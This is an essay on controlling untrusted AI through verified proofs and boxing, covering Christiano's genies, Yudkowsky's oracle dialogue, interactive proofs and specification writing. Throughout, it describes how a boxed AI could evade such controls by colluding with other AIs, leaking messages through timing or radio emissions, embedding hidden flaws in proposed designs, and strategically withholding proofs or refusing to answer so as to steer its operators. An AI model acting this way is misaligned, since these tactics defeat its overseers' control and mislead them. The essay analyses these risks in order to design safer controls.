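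The commenter nshepperd suggested a reason. Suppose the genies want paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. They could withhold every proof except one that leads people to release an AI that pursues a compromise among these goals, so that each genie gets some of what it wants. Christiano agreed that this would break the scheme. It requires genies that value people's generosity now above ruling the world later, for example because they only want to produce the first paperclip as soon as possible. Even jimrandomh thought real AIs were unlikely to meet this condition, since an AI that took over the world might find an unforeseen way to undo its punishment.

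Christiano later added a note to his post accepting that the argument had a gap. He wrote that the same kind of reasoning would show that a rational AI takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a conclusion he disagreed with. In that problem, a player can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a small prize. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take just that box. Taking both boxes always adds the small prize to whatever is in the closed one, yet players who take only the closed box end up richer.

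To repair his argument, he would have needed a way to prove what a rational agent will do, and nobody had one. An AI might even refrain from pressing its own reward button because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that the real button would be pressed only if the simulated AI held back.

A second, blunter note reads, "This scheme doesn't work at all," and refers readers to comments by Wei Dai and a commenter called cousin_it.

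### Two comments that sank the scheme

In a comment supporting Yudkowsky, cousin_it compared the scheme to "nightmare scenarios" of AI escape from discussions with Wei Dai that autumn. An AI that considers every computable world in which it might exist could behave very strangely. It might act just as people were about to shut it off, or conspire with other AIs. When a reader asked for an explanation, cousin_it wrote that such an AI could probably work out from its own programming that people run many AIs in boxes, and might also infer that aliens had built another AI that could turn out to be helpful.

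If this is right, a genie's reward might come from somewhere its owner doesn't control, and the claim that the others have nothing to offer fails. The reader objected that only an AI with infinite memory and time could learn so much from its source code. That is a good answer to the argument about aliens but a weaker one to the argument about other boxes, because a genie asked for a 3-bit proof can easily guess that others have been asked for similar ones.

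Wei Dai commented about two years later. Christiano had written in reply to jsteinhardt that it was "absolutely clear" that the genies should be honest. Wei Dai asked whether Christiano still thought so in light of *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a puzzle Wei Dai had devised. In it, one AI wants only paperclips and another wants only staples. A powerful being called Omega looks up the millionth digit of pi and gives one of them control of the universe.

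| Millionth digit | AI in control | What the universe can produce |
|---|---|---|
| odd | the paperclip AI | 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples |
| even | the staples AI | 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples |

Suppose neither AI has calculated the digit yet. If both plan to keep whatever control they get, the paperclip AI has a 1/2 chance of 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips. If they agree that the one in control will hand control to the other, it has a 1/2 chance of 10<sup>20</sup>. The staples AI gains just as much, so both would agree. Then the paperclip AI calculates that the digit is odd. Keeping the agreement will now bring it no paperclips, and the puzzle is whether it should do so anyway.

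Similarly, a genie doesn't know whether the proof it needs exists until it has searched. It could be a winner, which can earn its freedom, or a loser, which the owner will destroy no matter what it does. Wei Dai suggested that before the genies know which they are, they might commit to cooperating.

In the small case, such a commitment may not reduce a genie's chance of freedom. If all eight genies are honest, genies 4, 5 and 8 go free. If they follow the harmful plan, genies 4, 7 and 8 do. A genie that settles its policy before it knows which question it will get therefore has a 3/8 chance of freedom either way. Its second preference, to destroy the world, breaks the tie, so a genie with exactly the preferences that jimrandomh described could choose the harmful plan.

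The exact tie depends on the example, because each 0 in the extracted proof frees one genie. If the harmful proof had been 1000, the plan would have freed four genies, and even genies that cared only about their freedom would have had a reason to join it.

Genie 5 still has to sacrifice itself after finding the harmless proof, and people disagree about whether a rational agent would do so. In the discussion of the paperclip puzzle, one participant, who changed sides several times, argued that a winner who knows the digit owes nothing, because the world with an even digit doesn't exist. Another participant compared the agreement to a bet that pays $10,000 if the digit is even and costs $100 if it is odd. To someone who can't calculate the digit, the bet is worth $4,950 on average. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes that people who can't calculate the digit when they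 design an AI would probably want it to pay up later, even when it faces a proof that it has lost.

Christiano replied to Wei Dai that he had learned a lot since writing the post and that the scheme didn't work. He evidently took the underlying puzzle seriously, since *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* credits him with many of the ideas in a later attempt at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to solve a variant of it.

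This shows that the owner has to know how a superintelligence would settle a question on which the experts disagree, though it doesn't show that real AI systems would sacrifice themselves for one another. Christiano's scheme is meant to control more than Necula and Lee's, and in exchange it depends on what the producer wants and how it reasons, while their guarantee holds regardless of either.

### Questions with one answer

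If only one output is acceptable, N is 1 and log<sub>2</sub> N is 0, so a hostile producer that answers at all must send the same output as an honest one. Christiano had already mentioned this case in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, where people ask for a unique, machine-verifiable answer and look at it only if it passes the check. This approach needs no assumption about the AI's goals. The £5,600 tax bill in the example for Avni and colleagues' scheme is such an answer, as is the list of a number's prime factors in ascending order.

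Even a unique answer can have many valid proofs. This does no harm if the consumer's machine checks the proof, deletes it and displays only the answer.

Requiring a standard form can sometimes reduce a question's many correct answers to one. For example, the prime factors of a number with ten different prime factors can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, but only one is ascending. The commenter Oscar_Cunningham proposed a general method of this kind, in which the genie would supply a solution with a proof that it is the shortest, and the filter would check the proof and print only the solution. With a rule for breaking ties between equally short solutions, the genie would have no choice about which solution to supply.

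Such a proof has to rule out every shorter solution, so it may be impossibly long, like a proof that no selection of invoices matches a payment. Christiano doubted that, for the Riemann hypothesis, even a superintelligence could provide one short enough to check. The owner can instead try every shorter string, but another commenter, Jonathan_Graehl, put the practical limit at about 2<sup>70</sup> strings.

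### Tighter specifications

People can also shrink the set of acceptable outputs by adding requirements. Each requirement that halves the set takes one bit of choice away from the producer, but this helps only slowly if the requirement is unrelated to the harm. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> acceptable outputs and one in a million is harmful, which makes about 10<sup>24</sup> harmful outputs. After twenty unrelated requirements that each halve the set, the adversary still has about 10<sup>18</sup> harmful outputs to choose from. Reducing the expected number to one would take about eighty such requirements.

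A requirement aimed at a known harm can do much more. The requirement in *SWE-PROOF* that excluded oversized boxes worked because the people who wrote it knew what a bad answer looks like.

An added requirement can also make the result worse. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until the future scores well on a function its user has chosen. For safety it has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it scores extremely badly. As the user starts to reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. The device selects against futures in which the user presses the button, and a dead user can't press it, so the device can kill the user without being hostile. Likewise, if an indifferent producer optimises for something that favours harmful outputs, its output can be much more harmful than the average output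 that passes the check.

### Choosing by dice

A random choice helps only if it restricts what the producer can output before the producer answers. Picking at random from a long list of outputs that pass the check doesn't help if an adversarial producer wrote the list, because it can fill the list with harmful ones.

Valiant and Vazirani's constraints can do this without relying on honest genies if the consumer has an independent estimate of N. Christiano's owner needed truthful answers only to find the right number of constraints. A consumer who roughly knows N can choose that number directly, so that about two acceptable outputs meet all the constraints. The consumer then asks a single producer for one that does. If the producer sends nothing, the consumer draws new constraints, but only a limited number of times.

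Let f be the fraction of acceptable outputs that are harmful and R the number of draws. The expected number of harmful outputs that survive across all draws is R × f × N/2<sup>k</sup>. If one acceptable output in a million is harmful, two outputs survive each draw on average, and there are twenty draws, this number is 0.00004. The chance that the producer ever has a harmful output to send is therefore at most 1 in 25,000, whatever its goals and whether or not it cooperates with copies of itself. If the consumer has underestimated N by a factor of a thousand, about 2,000 outputs survive each draw, and the upper bound on that chance rises to 4%.

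The method has serious drawbacks. People rarely know how many acceptable programs or designs there are. Finding one that also satisfies dozens of arbitrary conditions on its bits could be too hard even for a superintelligence. The consumer must also be confident that harmful outputs are rare among the acceptable ones, and the checker provides no evidence about that. If most acceptable cures for cancer were as deadly as the ones Christiano imagined, a random cure would probably be deadly too.

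## Who chooses the theorem, and what a refusal to answer does

A producer has the least choice when people decide in advance exactly what it must prove and look only at whether it succeeded. Yudkowsky described such a system, the *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, in a dialogue on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety. People give the AI a statement, and the AI submits a proof from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The operators then destroy the verifier with thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel, presumably so that nothing the AI wrote into it can reach anyone.

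### From the Moon to a single bit

In the dialogue, Alice keeps proposing restrictions to make an AI safe, and Bob finds problems with them. Yudkowsky wrote the second half only as notes, but the argument is easy to follow.

| Alice's proposal | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| an AI that only answers questions | a mistake in its goals could make it want something else |
| a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | the currents in its chips also give off radio waves |
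| three layers of simulation, and no information about its hardware | it can manipulate the people who read its answers |
| no information about people | it can deduce a great deal from its own code |
| answers of only a few bits | it can send a message through the timing |
| control over the timing | what useful thing can anyone learn from a few bits? |
| asking which of two policies would better protect the world from dangerous AI | its answer could steer people towards a hostile AI |
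| a proof of a predetermined theorem, reduced to 0 or 1 | this might work, but it is now useless |

No machine can check which of two policies is better, so the AI can give whichever answer suits it. Alice hopes the AI will have no reason to lie, because it can't coordinate with AIs that people build later. Bob replies that it can coordinate with them, and Yudkowsky had said much the same of Christiano's genies.

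Fixing the theorem in advance removes most of this freedom. If the verifier is sound, the AI can't get a 1 for a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms, but it can still withhold a proof and get a 0 for a statement that does. Bob doesn't mention that possibility. He grants that the complete system "might actually work" and then discusses what anyone would do with it.

### Useless for what?

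Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. She thinks the oracle could take mathematics further than people would get in two hundred years. Bob asks how that would save the world. He speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where most of the work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them. Its researchers had hardly ever gone more than perhaps a week knowing exactly which theorem they wanted but not whether it was provable. Bob estimates that the oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's only a week or a month ahead.

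Bob's standard of usefulness is a *pivotal act*, which means using an AI to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. Yudkowsky explains this standard in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of dangers. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A safe but weak AI would not stop them. He writes that a sponge is also very safe, but building one doesn't prevent a competitor from ending the world six months later.

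By a more ordinary standard, Bob's objection applies much more to MIRI's research than to software. Someone who receives a program knows which theorem to ask about, because the program and the safety policy determine it. Serbanuta and colleagues' 1,325 theorems could all have been put to the oracle. The programs already existed, so their owners would have learned from one bit per theorem whether the programs met their specifications. A water company could likewise ask about the theorem that its control software never writes outside its own memory. If the answer is 1, the company has learned something valuable, and the AI has had no chance to add anything to the software.

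Bob could reply that secure waterworks won't stop anyone from building a hostile AI. That is a disagreement about how much the world needs from AI. If Yudkowsky is right that only a pivotal act would be enough, the oracle is close to useless, but if many smaller protections add up, it could do a lot of good.

### Letting the AI suggest the theorem

Alice asks whether the AI could suggest theorems too. For example, it might show people the form of a *tiling agent*, an AI that can build successors and prove that they will keep its goals. This would help with the part of the work MIRI finds hard, but Bob is now very worried.

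With a fixed theorem, the AI controls at most one bit, whether to submit a proof. If it can instead choose any of 1,048,576 true theorems that people would find interesting, its choice carries 20 bits, even though the verifier confirms every theorem. A theorem about an AI design also has to describe the design, which could take thousands of characters, and the AI would choose most of them.

Bob fears that the AI would smuggle in a "deadly trick of decision theory". His examples include blackmail and *Pascal's mugging*, in which someone controls an agent by promising it an enormous reward that is almost certainly imaginary. Suppose the AI proposes a design that provably keeps its goals but also gives in to threats. The proof is valid, but if people build the design, a hostile AI can take control of it by threatening it.

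The verifier works as before, but the producer now writes the policy. Arbital's closing advice is to say concretely how a restricted AI would save the world, because the details often show that the plan is unsafe or of little use.

### Proof by cross-examination

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 post, aims to get more out of a boxed AI without giving it more choice. It builds on Christiano's method of extracting an answer one bit at a time, which failed because nobody could trust a "no". To fix this, it uses *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier questions a much more capable prover and uses random choices to catch lies.

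*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) gives a simple example. A woman who can't tell red from green has two wallets, and a man claims that they are different colours. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks him which is which. If the wallets look the same to him, he has a 1/2 chance of guessing right each time. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so if he does, she can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference herself.

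The same idea works for the claim that a problem has no solution. Suppose a lamp has two switches, x and y, each 1 when on and 0 when off, and lights only when both are on. The product xy is 1 when both are on and 0 for the other three settings, so its sum over all four settings is the number of solutions, which is 1. A dishonest AI claims that the number is 0.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct formula is x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie. The AI therefore sends a wrong formula, 2x − 1, whose values add up to 0.
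2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The wrong formula gives 9, so the AI must now defend the claim that 5y, summed over y = 0 and y = 1, is 9. The correct sum is 5.
3. The verifier asks for the formula in y. The AI lies again and sends 3y + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4. The AI's formula gives 15. The verifier works out 5 × 4 = 20 and rejects the claim.

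Each lie forces the AI to tell another about a simpler problem, until the problem is simple enough for the verifier to solve. A wrong line crosses the correct one at most once, so if the verifier picks from a million numbers, each lie has at most a one-in-a-million chance of turning into a true claim. Four settings are easy to check directly. A hundred switches have about 10<sup>30</sup> settings, but the verifier would need only about a hundred rounds. More complicated conditions produce curves instead of lines, which can cross more often, but only a limited number of times.

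Computer scientists have shown that interactive proofs work for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This class, called PSPACE, includes perfect play in many board games and Oscar_Cunningham's question about which solution is the shortest, for which an ordinary proof might be impossibly long. The verifier can confirm each "no" along the way, so a genie can no longer convince it that no solution exists just by withholding one.

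The verifier's random choices must stay secret until the AI has committed to its answer. If the AI knew that the verifier would pick 5, it could send a wrong line that crosses the correct one at 5. The source of random numbers is therefore part of the trusted base. The AI also sends the verifier many messages instead of one, so the program that reads them has to withstand more attempts to break it.

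The AI's own workload may be a bigger obstacle. The post's author was unsure how much extra work the AI would need to do to answer the verifier's questions, and noted that the theoretical upper limit is too high to be very reassuring. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) begins to study interactive proofs with a single AI as a safety method, and aims for *doubly efficient* proofs, which keep the work manageable for both the AI and the verifier. Earlier researchers had concentrated on debates between two AIs in front of a weaker judge, an approach that assumes the two AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

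### What the 2022 post would ask for

The post lists several uses and is frank about their prospects.

| Use | Is it possible? | Is it pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| proofs, programs and hardware that meet a specification, finding security holes, breaking codes | pretty clearly | probably not |
| designs for nanotechnology | unclear | clearly |
| more powerful AI designs | probably | no |
| AI designs that people can understand | unclear | maybe |

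The clearly possible uses could bring their owner money and power. But there is a risk, according to the post, that investment in more capable AI would probably rise if the public learned of these uses.

For the last use, people would choose a class of programs simple enough to understand and ask the oracle for the one that scores best on some training objective. The oracle could not substitute a malicious program, because only one answer is correct. The best-scoring program could still be dangerous without an enemy having designed it, as the Outcome Pump was. The idea therefore depends on people being able to read the program and recognise the danger.

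One reader objected that a 1 from the box would show only that a nanotechnology design exists, which is little help to anyone who has to find it. The reply was that a series of yes-or-no questions can extract the whole design. This answers the objection, but the questions still need a formal statement of what the design must do. According to the post, the main obstacle is the lack of a mathematical definition of what people want.

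### Can people check an output that saves the world?

Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin* and claims that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable". He argues that any pivotal act people can't already perform relies on the AI knowing things they don't, so they can't work out from their own knowledge everything its plan will do. If they could, the AI would be weaker than people in that field.

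Christiano disagrees. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* suggests that much of his optimism comes from a belief that checking solutions is generally easy. He has pointed to research and development, where he thinks checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field.

Critics reply that checking a program can be harder than writing it. It is easy to write a program that stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it will stop. The author can keep to the kinds of program she understands, while the person checking has to deal with any program submitted.

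Proof-carrying code leaves this difficulty to the producer. The kernel's owner can safely run Necula and Lee's TCP filter without understanding why it shifts eight bytes by 46 places. People can therefore use an output they couldn't have produced and don't fully understand, as long as they can state what it must not do.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where people can't state the property they need proved. He imagines showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could require cold air and test for it without understanding from the drawings why the air comes out cold. But they would not know to ask whether the gas in the pipes is poisonous, so their specification would leave that out.

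His claim is therefore too broad if it means that people can check only what they understand. It is much more convincing for an output whose dangers nobody has thought of. To refute the claim in that case, someone would have to name a pivotal act and write down every way it could go badly wrong. The 2022 post's best candidate is nanotechnology, and its author did not feel qualified to judge how hard the specification would be.

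### Negotiating a policy

Nearly all these disputes are ultimately about who writes the rules. Necula and Lee gave this job to the designer of the code consumer (for instance, an operating system). They also suggested, as future work, that the code's producer and consumer might "negotiate" a policy while the system is running.

The producer would send the consumer a complete proposed policy, with a formula generator, proof rules and preconditions. If the consumer determined that the policy implied some basic notion of safety, it would accept programs with proofs under that policy. Necula and Lee had in mind a program that invents a new language and sends code in it to other machines.

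They didn't explain how the consumer would determine this. The obvious method is to make the producer prove it. The consumer keeps a short policy of its own, such as "read only the packet and the scratch memory", and the producer proves that every program the new policy accepts also obeys the consumer's policy. Appel's group later did something similar when it let producers introduce new type systems, provided they proved the typing rules correct.

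The consumer must accept only preconditions that it can make true. Suppose a producer proposes a policy with the precondition that every packet is at least 128 bytes long. A filter that always reads byte 100 is provably safe under that policy. But if the network also carries 64-byte packets, the filter will read past the end of those.

With these safeguards, even a hostile producer can do little harm by negotiating, because the consumer's short policy still applies. But the consumer must have such a policy. Lecture notes from the computer-security course *CSE 227* mention this drawback of proof-carrying code, saying that a compiler can't produce the proof if nobody knows the policy in advance. A kernel's owner can at least fall back on memory safety, but someone who asks an AI for a good treatment has no comparable rule for testing the AI's proposal.

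### When an AI drafts the specification

Several recent proposals would have an AI turn people's wishes into formal specifications. In an online discussion of Tegmark and Omohundro's manifesto, one critic pointed out that this only moves the original safety problem to the AI that writes the specification. In the critic's example, somebody tells an AI, in English, that nobody must be able to fly a certain plane into a building, and the AI writes a formal version. Another AI writes the plane's software and a proof that the software meets this specification, and a checker accepts the proof. The first AI must still be trustworthy, even though the second need not be.

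A rule that keeps the plane 100 metres away from every building would stop it from parking at an airport terminal, so the specification needs an exception. The AI might write one that allows the plane to approach buildings "on airport land" and rely on a map that marks some office blocks near the runway as airport land. Each line would look sensible to a reviewer. Philipp's experience suggests that careful review may miss such a flaw, since one of his specifications failed four independent reviews even though no AI was trying to deceive him.

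Another critic argued that even much simpler concepts cannot be formally defined. Nobody can write a formula that takes the colours of a million pixels and determines whether they show a dog. The best available definition is a neural network trained on pictures of dogs. A proof could then show only that some software agrees with the network, so people would have to trust whatever the network had learned.

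Omohundro replied that people can safely check proofs from untrusted AIs, and cited a 350-line program that checks all 40,000 theorems in a public collection in a few seconds. A participant answered that he understood this but expected to need an AI to write the right specifications. Omohundro's point is correct about proofs but does not answer the objection about specifications.

His other reply is better. He argued that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and that people can write these rules themselves and reuse them. For instance, every program should stay within its own memory and keep private data private. For dangerous equipment, he would start with rules that people already follow, such as the US health authorities' detailed rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and put them in a form that a machine can check.

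This would largely avoid the need for an AI to write the policy, but the guarantee would be narrower. Existing laboratory rules reflect the dangers people already know about, so an AI that discovers a new danger could follow every rule and still cause a disaster.

Interactive proofs don't help with choosing the theorem. Carlson hopes to use them to show that each generation of AI is safe before it takes over from the last, but somebody would first have to choose the property to prove and find a mathematical representation of it. Carlson calls the resulting argument a weak proof because the field lacks a precise definition of safety. The lamp example worked because "both switches are on" has an exact meaning.

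### What silence can mean

Even if people write a perfect specification themselves, the AI can decline to prove it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's dialogue points out that an AI that always tries its best can be questioned until it reveals a complete solution, while one that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble.

As with a rejected program, a missing proof may mean that the statement is false, that the axioms are too weak or that the proof is too hard to find. A strategic AI may also have found a proof and withheld it. A valid proof settles the question whatever the AI's motives, but how much people can infer from a missing proof depends on those motives. Suppose people think a statement has a 50% chance of being true, and an honest AI would find a proof for 90% of the true statements of this kind. If an honest AI finds no proof, the probability that the statement is true falls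 to about 9%. If the AI would have withheld any proof it found, the probability stays at 50%.

A strategic AI can steer people by withholding proofs, without ever submitting a false one. Suppose engineers have two designs for a dam controller, A and B, and ask for proofs that each keeps the water below a certain level. Both designs do, but B also has a weakness in its maintenance software, which the specification doesn't cover. The AI proves the theorem for B and submits nothing for A, so the engineers sensibly build B. Over twenty such decisions, the AI can choose any of 1,048,576 combinations of designs.

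*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* calls this a "potentially fatal obstacle". Interactive proofs expose part of the problem, because the AI can't get a false "no" accepted either. If it proves neither that a solution exists nor that none exists, people know that the question is still open, but not whether the AI was unable or unwilling to answer it.

The post suggests giving problems of different estimated difficulty to different AIs and replacing any that seem to be holding back. This should work best on routine problems. Serbanuta and colleagues' agent proved all its theorems, so a single failure in a similar run would look suspicious. But when nine models together solve only 12.9% of a set of tasks, another failure is almost no evidence of holding back. People would most want a superintelligence's help with unsolved problems, for which there is no success rate to compare it with.

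Using several AIs makes a proof harder to withhold, because one honest AI capable of finding it is enough to reveal it. MIRI warns that sufficiently advanced AIs might coordinate by reasoning about one another's code. Adding more AIs would then help only if at least one were both honest and capable enough to find the proof, and people could not know this until it produced a proof that the others had withheld.

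The post also suggests deciding in advance which question to ask after each possible response. A plan with ten questions, each of which the AI either answers or doesn't, has up to 1,024 paths. The AI can choose among these paths but can't add a new one, so people could examine where each one leads before they start. The post acknowledges that people may not be able to write a plan that leads to a pivotal act. If they instead choose each step after seeing what the AI proves, they give it more influence over the plan.

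### Who pays for a refusal

In 1996, rejecting a program mainly hurt its producer. If the kernel refused a packet filter, the application that supplied it received no packets, but the rest of the machine kept running. The producer therefore had a strong reason to try again. Rejection may be no setback for a hostile AI, and it harms the people who needed the output.

Suppose a city relies on an AI to plan its electricity supply. Each evening the AI must submit a plan for the next day, with a proof that 15% of the generating capacity stays in reserve. One winter evening it submits nothing. The checker has worked as intended, since it has accepted no unsafe plan, but the city still needs electricity in the morning.

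The AI then offers a plan with a valid proof that 10% stays in reserve. The operators may well accept it, because 15% might be impossible that day and engineers often have to compromise. If this happens every few weeks, the AI will have changed the policy without proposing a change, by choosing which versions to satisfy. This can happen even if the AI isn't acting strategically. Danial and Khan's model also switched to simpler specifications when a requirement was hard to prove.

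The city can protect itself by preparing its own plan for such evenings and keeping its policy unchanged when a proof is missing. If the city's plan burns 5% more fuel than the AI's, the AI can waste 5% of a day's fuel by refusing. If the city has closed its planning office and nobody remembers how to do the work, a refusal could leave it without electricity for the whole day, and the operators would probably accept whatever reserve the AI was willing to prove.
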